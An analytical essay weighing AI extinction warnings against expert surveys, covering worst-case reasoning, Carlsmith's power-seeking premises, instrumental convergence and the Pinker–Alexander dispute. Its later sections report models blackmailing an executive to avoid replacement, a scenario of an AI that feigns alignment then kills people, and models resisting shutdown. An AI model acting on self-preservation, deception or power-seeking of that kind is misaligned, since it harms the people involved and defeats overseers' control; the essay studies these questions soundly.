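O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. News stories about the AI Impacts survey instead gave the impression that researchers fear AI could wipe out humanity. The same people could produce both results, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction at some point and a near certainty of AI-written propaganda next year might name propaganda as the biggest worry.

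The UCL team's figure for existential risk also depends on how it categorized the answers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), written by the team member who coded most of the answers, lists "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, and "disempowerment" at 1.0%. AI Impacts' question would cover some of those fears, but adding both categories to existential risk (3.4% before rounding) gives at most 8.4%.

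Researchers who are optimistic about AI can also have serious fears about it. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits would outweigh or match its risks. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of their respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Some of the conflict remains, though, because someone who really believed in a 5% chance of everyone dying would have a strong reason to put it at the top of the list. Perhaps many researchers think of it as far off, or don't take their own number quite literally. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, warns against treating the answers as reliable forecasts. She defends them mainly as evidence against the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

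Both surveys also depend on who chose to answer. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but it analysed answers from only about 4% of the people it invited. AI Impacts paid its respondents and got a higher response rate, but most of the people it contacted still didn't reply. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part because of how AI Impacts framed its questions. If many sceptics did the same, the median is too high.

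Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Her most convincing check is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety enthusiasts alone cannot have produced the figure. But people who had barely considered the matter may have picked a small round number.

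Dates are even more sensitive to wording than probabilities. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the median answer was decades later, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap at more than 69 years. A speaker can make experts sound alarmed or relaxed by citing only one of these dates.

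### Placing three warnings in the range

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories gave no probability or date and asked only that governments and others take the problem seriously. At least half of AI Impacts' respondents put the risk at 5% or more, so they would presumably find the statement reasonable. The UCL results are only weak evidence against it, because the signatories asked for one priority among several and did not claim that extinction should worry people most.

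Signing did not require a high estimate either. Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who signed, told Fortune that the odds are "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. The statement itself therefore passes the first marker easily, but citing its signatories as hundreds of experts predicting extinction would inflate it.

Coxon's warning is harder to compare with expert opinion because it makes two claims. One is about what people in AI companies believe, which he was well placed to know after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hubinger confirmed it for himself and his colleagues. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" of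 irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The views of these senior people don't show that everyone building AI agrees. Marcus rejects Coxon's prediction but accepts his testimony as evidence that such thinking is common, though presumably not universal, in the two companies.

The other claim is that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. None of the four surveys in the table supports a high probability of that. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave only a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Most thought such machines would probably arrive well after 2030, and extinction would require them to arrive and then the worst possible outcome to follow. The Delphi experts gave many risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but their examples of catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths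 would be horrific, but that is about one eight-thousandth of humanity. The Delphi result supports Amodei's warning about a botnet causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage much better than it supports Coxon's.

Coxon's "could" keeps his sentence within the range of expert opinion, because it would be true even if the chance were 1%. It also makes the sentence less informative than Hubinger's, which includes a number. A television viewer who hears that humanity might be gone in five years may well infer a much higher probability than most experts would accept.

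Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. The claim has no date, and it is conditional, so comparing it with AI Impacts' 5% takes an extra step. If superintelligence is the only way that AI could cause extinction, then:

P(extinction) = P(someone builds it) × P(extinction if someone builds it)

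A researcher who puts the total at 5% and sees an even chance that someone builds superintelligence must think that building it would carry a 10% chance of extinction. To agree with the book and still arrive at 5%, the researcher would have to put the chance of superintelligence at only about 5%. Few seem to think it that unlikely, given the forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that outperform people at every task. The calculation is rough, because superintelligence requires more than that and the two medians may not describe the same people. But the gap is so large that better data would probably not close it.

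The book's near certainty is therefore beyond what most AI researchers find plausible. Kaufmann's rule that one marker is enough would make it threat inflation, but that judgment seems hasty. Yudkowsky and Soares have published their argument, so outsiders can challenge each step. Marcus did so and found it weakest on how an AI would kill everyone. A claim so far from the usual range needs an unusually good argument, and a reader should judge it on that argument. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot, however, fairly present their near certainty as the view of the field.

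### Can any expert be disinterested?

Kaufmann's marker relies on disinterested experts, but AI company staff have a financial stake, and people who work on AI safety usually chose the field because they were already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much such selection can matter. Before a Harvard event about existential risk, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the median among AI researchers. The question was slightly different and the audience answered more than two years later, but interest in the subject probably explains much of the gap.

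Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than the staff of leading companies. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of a safety event, explains that university researchers became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", when earlier generations had promised too much and damaged the field's reputation. The academics' scepticism may therefore partly reflect a wish to protect their reputations, rather than evidence that the danger is small.

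Expert opinion from outside the AI field is only a partial check on a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) is a survey of national security experts, including former senior officials and retired admirals and generals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. These experts have less at stake in AI than the people who build it, but they also know less about how it works. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a pause in AI development, supported the survey.

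Grace's check on respondents who had hardly thought about the subject has the same weakness, because the people with the least stake in the answer had also considered it least. With AI, readers usually have to give up some expertise to get more independence. They can respond by comparing groups whose biases probably differ. Interviewees from both companies and universities told Field and colleagues they were worried about AI automating AI research, and 20 of the 25 ranked it among the most severe and urgent risks. Agreement between these groups is stronger evidence than another high estimate from someone at a safety organisation.

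### Can anyone know the range at the time?

Realists doubt that anyone can tell where plausible opinion ends until events have settled the matter, and that doubt has some force here. In July 2025, Brookings confidently stated that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, even at the level of an ordinary technician. A year later, *Pacing the Frontier* said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating it. Anyone who had treated the Brookings view as the sensible middle would have had to revise that judgment within months. The AI Impacts answers in the table are older still, and AI has improved greatly since researchers gave them.

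But surveys can show, imperfectly, what informed people think today, even though nobody can be sure that the truth lies within that range. During the bomber gap, all the American intelligence agencies at first accepted forecasts that turned out far too high, so an official who repeated them was wrong without going beyond expert opinion. The first marker can therefore show that a speaker has departed from what experts believed at the time, which is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it can't show that the speaker is wrong.

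The range should also narrow as evidence comes in, at least if experts disagree about facts more than values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the arguments people make in public may not be the ones that convinced them. Still, evidence about the speed of progress is already arriving, so a reader can check whether each side changes its estimates in response. It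 is much harder to test safely whether people could recover from the worst failures.

### Could the experts share a mistaken idea?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. In his 2025 paper *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that the idea rests on three mistakes: that a machine can have general intelligence at all, that it would have goals and a wish to survive as people do, and that superior intelligence would give it almost unlimited power over the physical world. If he is right, a survey of experts can't reveal the problem, because experts who share the mistaken idea will base all their answers on it.

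Researchers' forecasts for two wordings of nearly the same milestone differed by more than 69 years, which gives Mueller some support. If the researchers had a clear idea of what they were predicting, such a small change in wording should not have mattered so much.

But his criticism of "general" intelligence has become less important, because many warnings no longer depend on it. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be generally intelligent, and neither would the botnet that Amodei fears. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* observes that AI researchers now struggle to name a concrete task they are sure AI will not be able to do soon. A system that could do nearly all such tasks would be dangerous in the wrong hands, whether or not anyone called it AGI.

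Mueller's point about power is harder to answer. A machine that reasons very well does not automatically control factories, armies or food supplies, and anyone who warns of extinction has to explain how it would gain that control. Marcus makes much the same complaint, although he accepts that superintelligence will presumably exist one day. He says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction explain carefully how a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would kill everyone. Researchers gave AI Impacts estimates of how likely extinction was, but those estimates do not show how it would happen.

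## Checking for worst-case reasoning

A warning can stay within the range of expert opinion and still mislead people if the speaker describes what could happen but not how likely it is. Possibilistic reasoning means acting on possible outcomes without weighing their likelihood. Someone who reasons this way can give the gravest answer to every question, and so can easily show Kaufmann's second marker, worst-case claims across unrelated questions.

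### The one percent doctrine

The best-known example of worst-case reasoning comes from Vice President Dick Cheney. In November 2001, the director of the CIA told him that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. According to Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

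Cheney had some reason to worry. According to London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a Libyan informant had told the CIA that a group co-founded by one of the scientists once offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack on a city would be so terrible that even a 1% chance would justify great effort to prevent it. But Cheney was wrong to treat that chance as a certainty. Doing so overstates the probability a hundredfold, and a government that does it cannot distinguish the threat from one with a 50% chance.

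No government could apply the rule consistently, either. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) pointed out that nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, and that the Bush administration obviously did not treat every such threat as certain. The magazine concluded that the doctrine mainly gave officials an excuse to ignore analysis they disliked. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* objected that the doctrine made mere suspicion the standard for action. The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, adds that this kind of thinking takes time and money away from working out which threats are likely.

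A reader can check an AI warning for the same fault by asking whether the speaker would want a different response if the chance of disaster fell from 10% to 0.1%. New Humanist argued in late 2025 that for some advocates, preventing extinction has become a "sacred value", a commitment that overrides any weighing of costs and benefits. The magazine does not show how many advocates think this way. An advocate who gives a probability and says what would lower it probably does not.

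### For and against thinking about worst cases

Benjamin Friedman, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shows how a speaker can inflate a threat without lying. Suppose you warn someone on a beginners' ski slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories are true, but you have left out that an avalanche in New Hampshire is very unlikely. A speaker misleads people in the same way by describing how a superintelligent machine might kill everyone to frighten them about today's chatbots, without explaining how the chatbots would lead to such a machine. Friedman admits that it can be hard to tell prudent warning from inflation, especially when it is the speaker's job to warn.

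Listeners often don't notice the missing probability. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and largely ignore the odds, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. One experiment he cites asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18, so people could take odds into account when the outcome didn't frighten them. An audience that hears AI "could kill everyone" may react much the same whether the speaker means 1% or 50%.

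The sociologist Frank Furedi argues that people in public life used to ask what would probably happen and now ask what could possibly go wrong, and that officials increasingly treat their own ignorance as a reason for fear. Debate about AI is particularly prone to this kind of reasoning because nobody can refute a "what if" about a system that does not exist yet.

In his 2006 book *Worst Cases*, the disaster sociologist Lee Clarke defends possibilistic thinking as a supplement to probability. He argues that rare disasters do happen, and organisations that plan only for likely events are unprepared for them. For an event with no precedent, the official probability may be little better than a guess. This is a good argument for planning. An AI company should work out how it would shut down a rogue model even if it doubts it will ever have to. But planning for an emergency does not show how likely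 it is, so advocates should not use the plan as evidence for the threat.

Some advocates also object when critics set AI catastrophe aside as "speculative". AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against treating speculative risks as a separate category with lower priority. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concedes that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but replies that governments have to prioritise and do not worry much about alien invasions. The comparison with aliens is weaker now that AI models have broken into computer networks, because those break-ins provide at least some evidence from which to start estimating the risk.

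Critics can ignore probability too. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis calls the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact" and lists earlier predictions of disaster, such as mass famine, that did not come true. A long record of false alarms is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk, but it cannot show that the chance is zero. Lewis makes the opposite mistake from Cheney by treating a chance he considers small as impossible.

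### The argument from a tiny chance

People who warn about AI catastrophe make two different arguments. One is that even a tiny chance of an immense loss is enough reason to act. The other is that catastrophe is likely, or at least far from unlikely. Critics often attack only the first and believe they have answered both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the tiny-chance argument in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Suppose that some project reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. Then:

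10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

The project's expected value, the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability, would be 100 million lives. Bostrom uses a probability, so he isn't reasoning exactly as Cheney did, but the stakes are so large that the probability hardly matters. If the project were a thousand times less effective, it would still be worth 100,000 lives. This makes the argument open to the charge of possibilism, because it would support acting on almost any story about extinction. It also gives little guidance on what to do, because a tiny chance that slowing AI would deprive humanity of its defence against some other disaster would count for just as much.

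Random errors in the estimates can also make the top-ranked risks look more important than they are. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse to this problem. When people estimate the importance of many causes and each estimate contains random error, the cause that ranks first will often be one they overestimated. The least certain estimates have the most room for such errors. titotal says that the analysis is not rigorous science, and the figure in the title is part of a question about a model, so it does not justify simply dividing a risk estimate by 50,000. Still, *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* notes a pattern that fits in *The Precipice*, where the philosopher Toby Ord ranks unforeseen human-made risks above nuclear war and climate change, which researchers understand much better.

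AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers" draw attention away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) replies to several critics who make this claim. It finds no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the boom in AI investment, and points out that more money could pay for work on both present and future harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that the tiny-chance argument does little harm to other causes, and the argument itself may still be wrong.

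A more modest version is easier to defend. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* concludes that AI risk deserves urgent investigation and precautionary measures. Unlike Cheney's reasoning, which treated a 1% chance as a certainty, this argument supports a response that might be reasonable at odds of 1%. It would not by itself justify a worldwide ban.

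### The argument that catastrophe is likely

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. If they are right, anyone who cares about people alive now has reason to stop it, even without counting immense numbers of future lives. They may well be mistaken, but replying that "anything is possible" does not address their argument, because they claim this outcome is nearly certain.

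*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) made a more cautious case. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the danger into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, to do the same. Carlsmith compares the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

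| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
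| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied together** | **about 5%** | **about 0.2%** |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Even 5% is a 1-in-20 chance, so his argument doesn't rest on a tiny probability. He also didn't assume the worst case for each premise. For example, he gave the premise about alignment only a 40% chance because he thought developers might find it fairly easy to train away many tendencies to seek power.

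If we multiply the probabilities of only the first four premises, Carlsmith's numbers give about a 14% chance of a trillion dollars' damage from power-seeking AI, and the superforecasters' give about 10%. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what happens next. Carlsmith thinks people may well contain such failures through recalls, new laws or international agreements, but he sees a substantial chance that they won't. The superforecasters are almost certain that people will contain them. They also doubt that losing power to AI would necessarily be an existential catastrophe, a question Carlsmith considers partly ethical.

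A long chain of premises can make a risk look too small. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to only 35%, and people may be reluctant to go above 90% even when they should. They may also judge each premise without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. When the superforecasters judged the whole scenario directly, they gave it 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Ben Garfinkel says that his answers implied a 0.4% risk, though he would have guessed a couple of percent. Soares's answers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* imply a risk of at least 77%. He thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right.

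But a forecaster can also go wrong by giving a single overall probability without estimating each step, because they may overlook how many things have to happen. Carlsmith worried that his scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

### When bad outcomes share a cause

Kaufmann's second marker depends on whether the questions are related. Take five questions about AI: when very powerful systems will arrive, how fast they will then improve, how hard alignment will be, how companies will behave and how governments will respond. Suppose a speaker assumes the worst tenth of possible outcomes on each. If the questions are independent, the chance that all five turn out that badly is:

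0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance of some underlying condition that makes all five questions more likely to go badly. The table shows what happens as the condition's influence grows, while each question's overall chance of going badly stays at 10%.

| Chance that each question goes badly if the condition holds | Chance that all five go badly |
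|---|---|
| 10% (the condition has no influence) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 320 |
| 70% | about 1 in 60 |
| 100% | 1 in 10 |

The same worst-case scenario could therefore be very unlikely or a serious possibility. Someone who assumes the worst on all five questions should be able to name the condition that connects the answers and explain how strongly it connects them.

Timelines and speed are probably closely linked, because if AI can automate AI research, powerful systems could arrive early and then improve quickly. But a speaker may still be choosing an extreme date. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, gives a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. By that forecast, someone who plans for 2027 is planning for the earliest quarter of outcomes. In *Toby Ord on where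 AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argues for a broad range of dates and thinks that AI able to transform society is probably a decade away.

The difficulty of alignment is less closely linked to speed. Fast progress would leave researchers less time, but it would not make an easy problem hard. Bates finds in *Dissolving AI Risk* that whether alignment turns out to be easy is the best early sign of whether the overall risk is low or high. The conduct of companies and governments matters much more if alignment is hard, because if it is easy, even a careless company might do little lasting damage.

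Companies may well behave worse when progress is fast, because a small lead becomes more valuable and safety work takes time. Governments might fall behind rapid change, but frightening incidents can also push them to act. Carlsmith expected this kind of correction and gave the example of nuclear accidents, which led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 were a similar reaction. If bad news on one question makes a better response on another more likely, the chance that all five go badly could be lower than the table suggests.

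Amodei's September essay does fairly well on this check. He took an alarming view of the speed of progress and named a cause, AI that helps to build better AI. But his proposals assume that companies and governments can still cooperate, so he did not assume the worst about them. Coxon was more pessimistic about both the timing and the companies' conduct. He linked the two through the race between companies, which is plausible, but a race does not make a technical problem unsolvable, so he would need a separate reason to think that alignment will fail.

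### Thorstad's critique and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained case that advocates overstate these risks, in a blog series that examines prominent estimates of existential risk one at a time. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* explains that he began with climate change, then spent three parts on Carlsmith's AI report before turning to biological threats. He argues that some estimates are too high by several orders of magnitude and rest on very little evidence. This complaint differs from Furedi's, because an advocate can weigh probabilities carefully and still start from bad estimates.

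Thorstad's answers in his review of Carlsmith's report implied a risk of 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Two answers account for most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. He gave 0.1% to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 0.5% to the premise that the damage would grow into permanent loss of human power. One reader of the reviews laughed at the total and advised the reviewers to practise calibration, which means matching their confidence to how often they are right. Another replied that extremely low probabilities are not wrong in principle, but that some of the reviewers' numbers still seemed ridiculous.

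A better reply is that Thorstad's arguments don't support odds as low as 1 in 5 million. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that he mainly finds a lack of support for the claim that AI systems will seek power, rather than offering a full case against it. If advocates have failed to prove something, a reader should be less confident in it, but odds that low need strong positive evidence of safety.

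Thorstad gives his most careful version of the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Advocates often argue that power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, so systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad replies that money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, advocates must show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

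He accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he thinks that such examples come mostly from very simple systems, and that language models understand human morality much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

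The GPT-4o test is weak evidence, because a model that can explain why an act is wrong may still do it. The Hugging Face incident also shows that agents far more capable than the one that collected keys can pursue the wrong targets. Thorstad's demand for evidence about degree is harder to meet, because the incident does not show that a more capable system would try to take power from humanity as a whole.

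## Checking how hostile intent is inferred from capability

In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer proposed a simple formula for how one state judges the danger from another:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the threat disappears if either is zero. Americans don't fear Britain's nuclear weapons, for example, because they see no British intent to use them against the United States.

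Capability is usually easier to estimate than intent. Satellites can photograph missiles, and an AI company can measure how well a model writes software. An observer who can't see intent may therefore infer it from capability, which risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a new AI model is twice as capable as the last one. If the estimate of intent stays the same, the perceived threat doubles. If the observer also doubles the estimate of intent because the model is more capable, the perceived threat quadruples, even though nobody has learned anything about what the model tends to do.

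That inference could still be correct if intent does grow with capability, and many AI safety advocates argue that it will. Kaufmann's last two markers, double standards of evidence and circular logic, help to check whether they apply this argument fairly.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's capability to do something from its propensity, or tendency to try. Propensity can replace intent in Singer's formula without any claim that the system has conscious wishes. Warnings about misuse don't need to establish the system's propensity, because the intent is the criminal's.

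### The security dilemma and the realist reply

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how two states that only want to be safe can come to see each other as enemies. One buys weapons to protect itself. The other can't be sure why, so it buys weapons too, and the first state sees this as a sign of hostility. The problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for defence look the same as weapons for attack.

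Jervis also thought that leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. They blame a hostile strategy for what may be an accident, confusion or a reaction to their own conduct. People can make this form of attribution error about machines too. Someone who learns that an AI model attacked a real company may assume that the model wanted to, when the cause could have been a confusing instruction or a badly built test.

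Realists reply that nobody can be sure of a rival's intentions, and that intentions can change. A friendly government may lose the next election, and its successor will inherit its missiles.

For AI, the realist reply justifies some precautions, such as restricting and testing a very capable system before anyone has evidence that it is dangerous. But someone who goes from "we cannot rule out that it is hostile" to "it is hostile" repeats Cheney's mistake. The realist reply also can't explain why Americans worry more about North Korea's few warheads than about Britain's larger arsenal. In practice, people estimate intent from whatever evidence they have.

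### From goals to power-seeking

The AI argument tries to do better than "we cannot know". It gives a reason to expect that capable systems will seek power, even if nobody wants them to:

1. Goals and intelligence can vary independently. A system could be brilliant at planning and still aim at almost anything, so intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
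2. Training may give a system goals that its developers did not intend.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and nearly all of them require the system to keep running. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.
4. A system that plans well will recognise this, so it will tend to gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.
5. If it is much better at this than people are, they will lose control of it.

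A toy example shows why the third step sounds plausible. A system can either let its developers switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, there is a 3-in-4 chance that it will prefer to stay on. If staying on let it reach 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99%. Summerfield and colleagues cite a mathematical result of this kind, in which gathering power brings the highest reward on average across all theoretically possible goals.

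But developers do not choose goals at random. If they train a system to stop when someone tells it to, the 3-in-4 figure no longer applies, and the outcome depends on how well the training worked. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second step, which is an engineering question that reasoning about goals in general cannot settle.

John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, makes a similar argument about states. He says states seek power whatever else they want, because no world government will protect them and a state that doesn't survive can't pursue any other aim. Both arguments predict behaviour from the actor's situation rather than its character, so neither depends on the attribution error.

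They also share a weakness, because an actor may find power useful but care about other things more. Thorstad's point about robbing a bank applies to states as well as to AI. Plenty of states could conquer a weaker neighbour and don't, and many realists think that states usually want only enough power to be safe.

Intent should be easier to study in existing AI models than it was in the Soviet leadership. Researchers can put the same model through the same situation many times and change one detail, whereas nobody can replay the Cold War with a different Soviet leader.

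The AI argument moves in one direction, from goals and planning ability to power-seeking, so it is not circular in itself. It becomes circular when someone assumes that a model seeks power, therefore reads an ambiguous action as scheming, and then cites that action as evidence that the model seeks power.

### Pinker's objections and Alexander's reply

The psychologist Steven Pinker has criticised this argument for years. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In his view, people have a drive to dominate because they evolved by competing with one another, and he saw no reason why a machine designed by engineers would share it.

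Pinker's point about intelligence and wanting is the orthogonality thesis, the first step of the argument he rejects. The thesis supports both his conclusion that a brilliant machine need not be power-hungry and the advocates' conclusion that it need not be kind. They disagree about the third and fourth steps, according to which a system with no drive to dominate could still seek power because power is useful. Pinker's comparison with human evolution doesn't answer that claim.

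He also objected in the same book that an AI clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what people meant by their instructions. That is probably true, and today's language models understand instructions very well. But a system can understand what people want and still not act on it, just as an employee can understand what an employer wants and not do it.

The dispute became more personal in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport. He stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paper clips.

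In October, Alexander (2026) answered Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, beginning with Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising until it becomes omniscience. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass human intelligence. He saw no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of that. He added that abilities tend to rise together, so the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

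Alexander has the stronger argument in this exchange. He could cite Pinker's doubt in 2023 that the technology would improve exponentially, and AI has improved enormously since. Pinker is still right that a system can't work out everything by thinking, and the need for experiments might slow a dangerous AI down. But this part of the dispute is entirely about capability, and the fact that models keep getting more capable does not show what the next one will try to do.

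In November, Pinker (2026) discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In one of the scenario's two endings, a superintelligent AI behaves so well that people think they have solved alignment. It then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written as a letter to both men, Robbins (2026) says that Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points".

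The scenario also deserves scrutiny because an AI that behaves perfectly until the day it attacks would show people only good behaviour beforehand, and it is not obvious what could reassure them. Robbins observes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They disagree about the nature of the machine, and there is now a good deal of evidence about how these machines behave.

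### Blackmail, sabotage and the lesson of the talking chimps

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment, gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

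Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think researchers have read too much into studies like this. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all his team's sessions with another chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

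Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals of its own. They say that many claims rest on anecdotes and that studies often lack a hypothesis or a proper control group. They also say that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming and describe models in language that implies human motives. In the blackmail study, the researchers acknowledged that the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result shows that models are capable of blackmail but is little evidence of how often they would try it in ordinary use.

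They also suggest a check, which is to keep the structure of an experiment but change the story. A model told to recommend one dessert will sometimes switch when it then hears that another is better, and nobody would find that sinister. A model that wavers between finishing its work and obeying an order to shut down also has two conflicting instructions, but people cite its behavior as evidence of existential risk.

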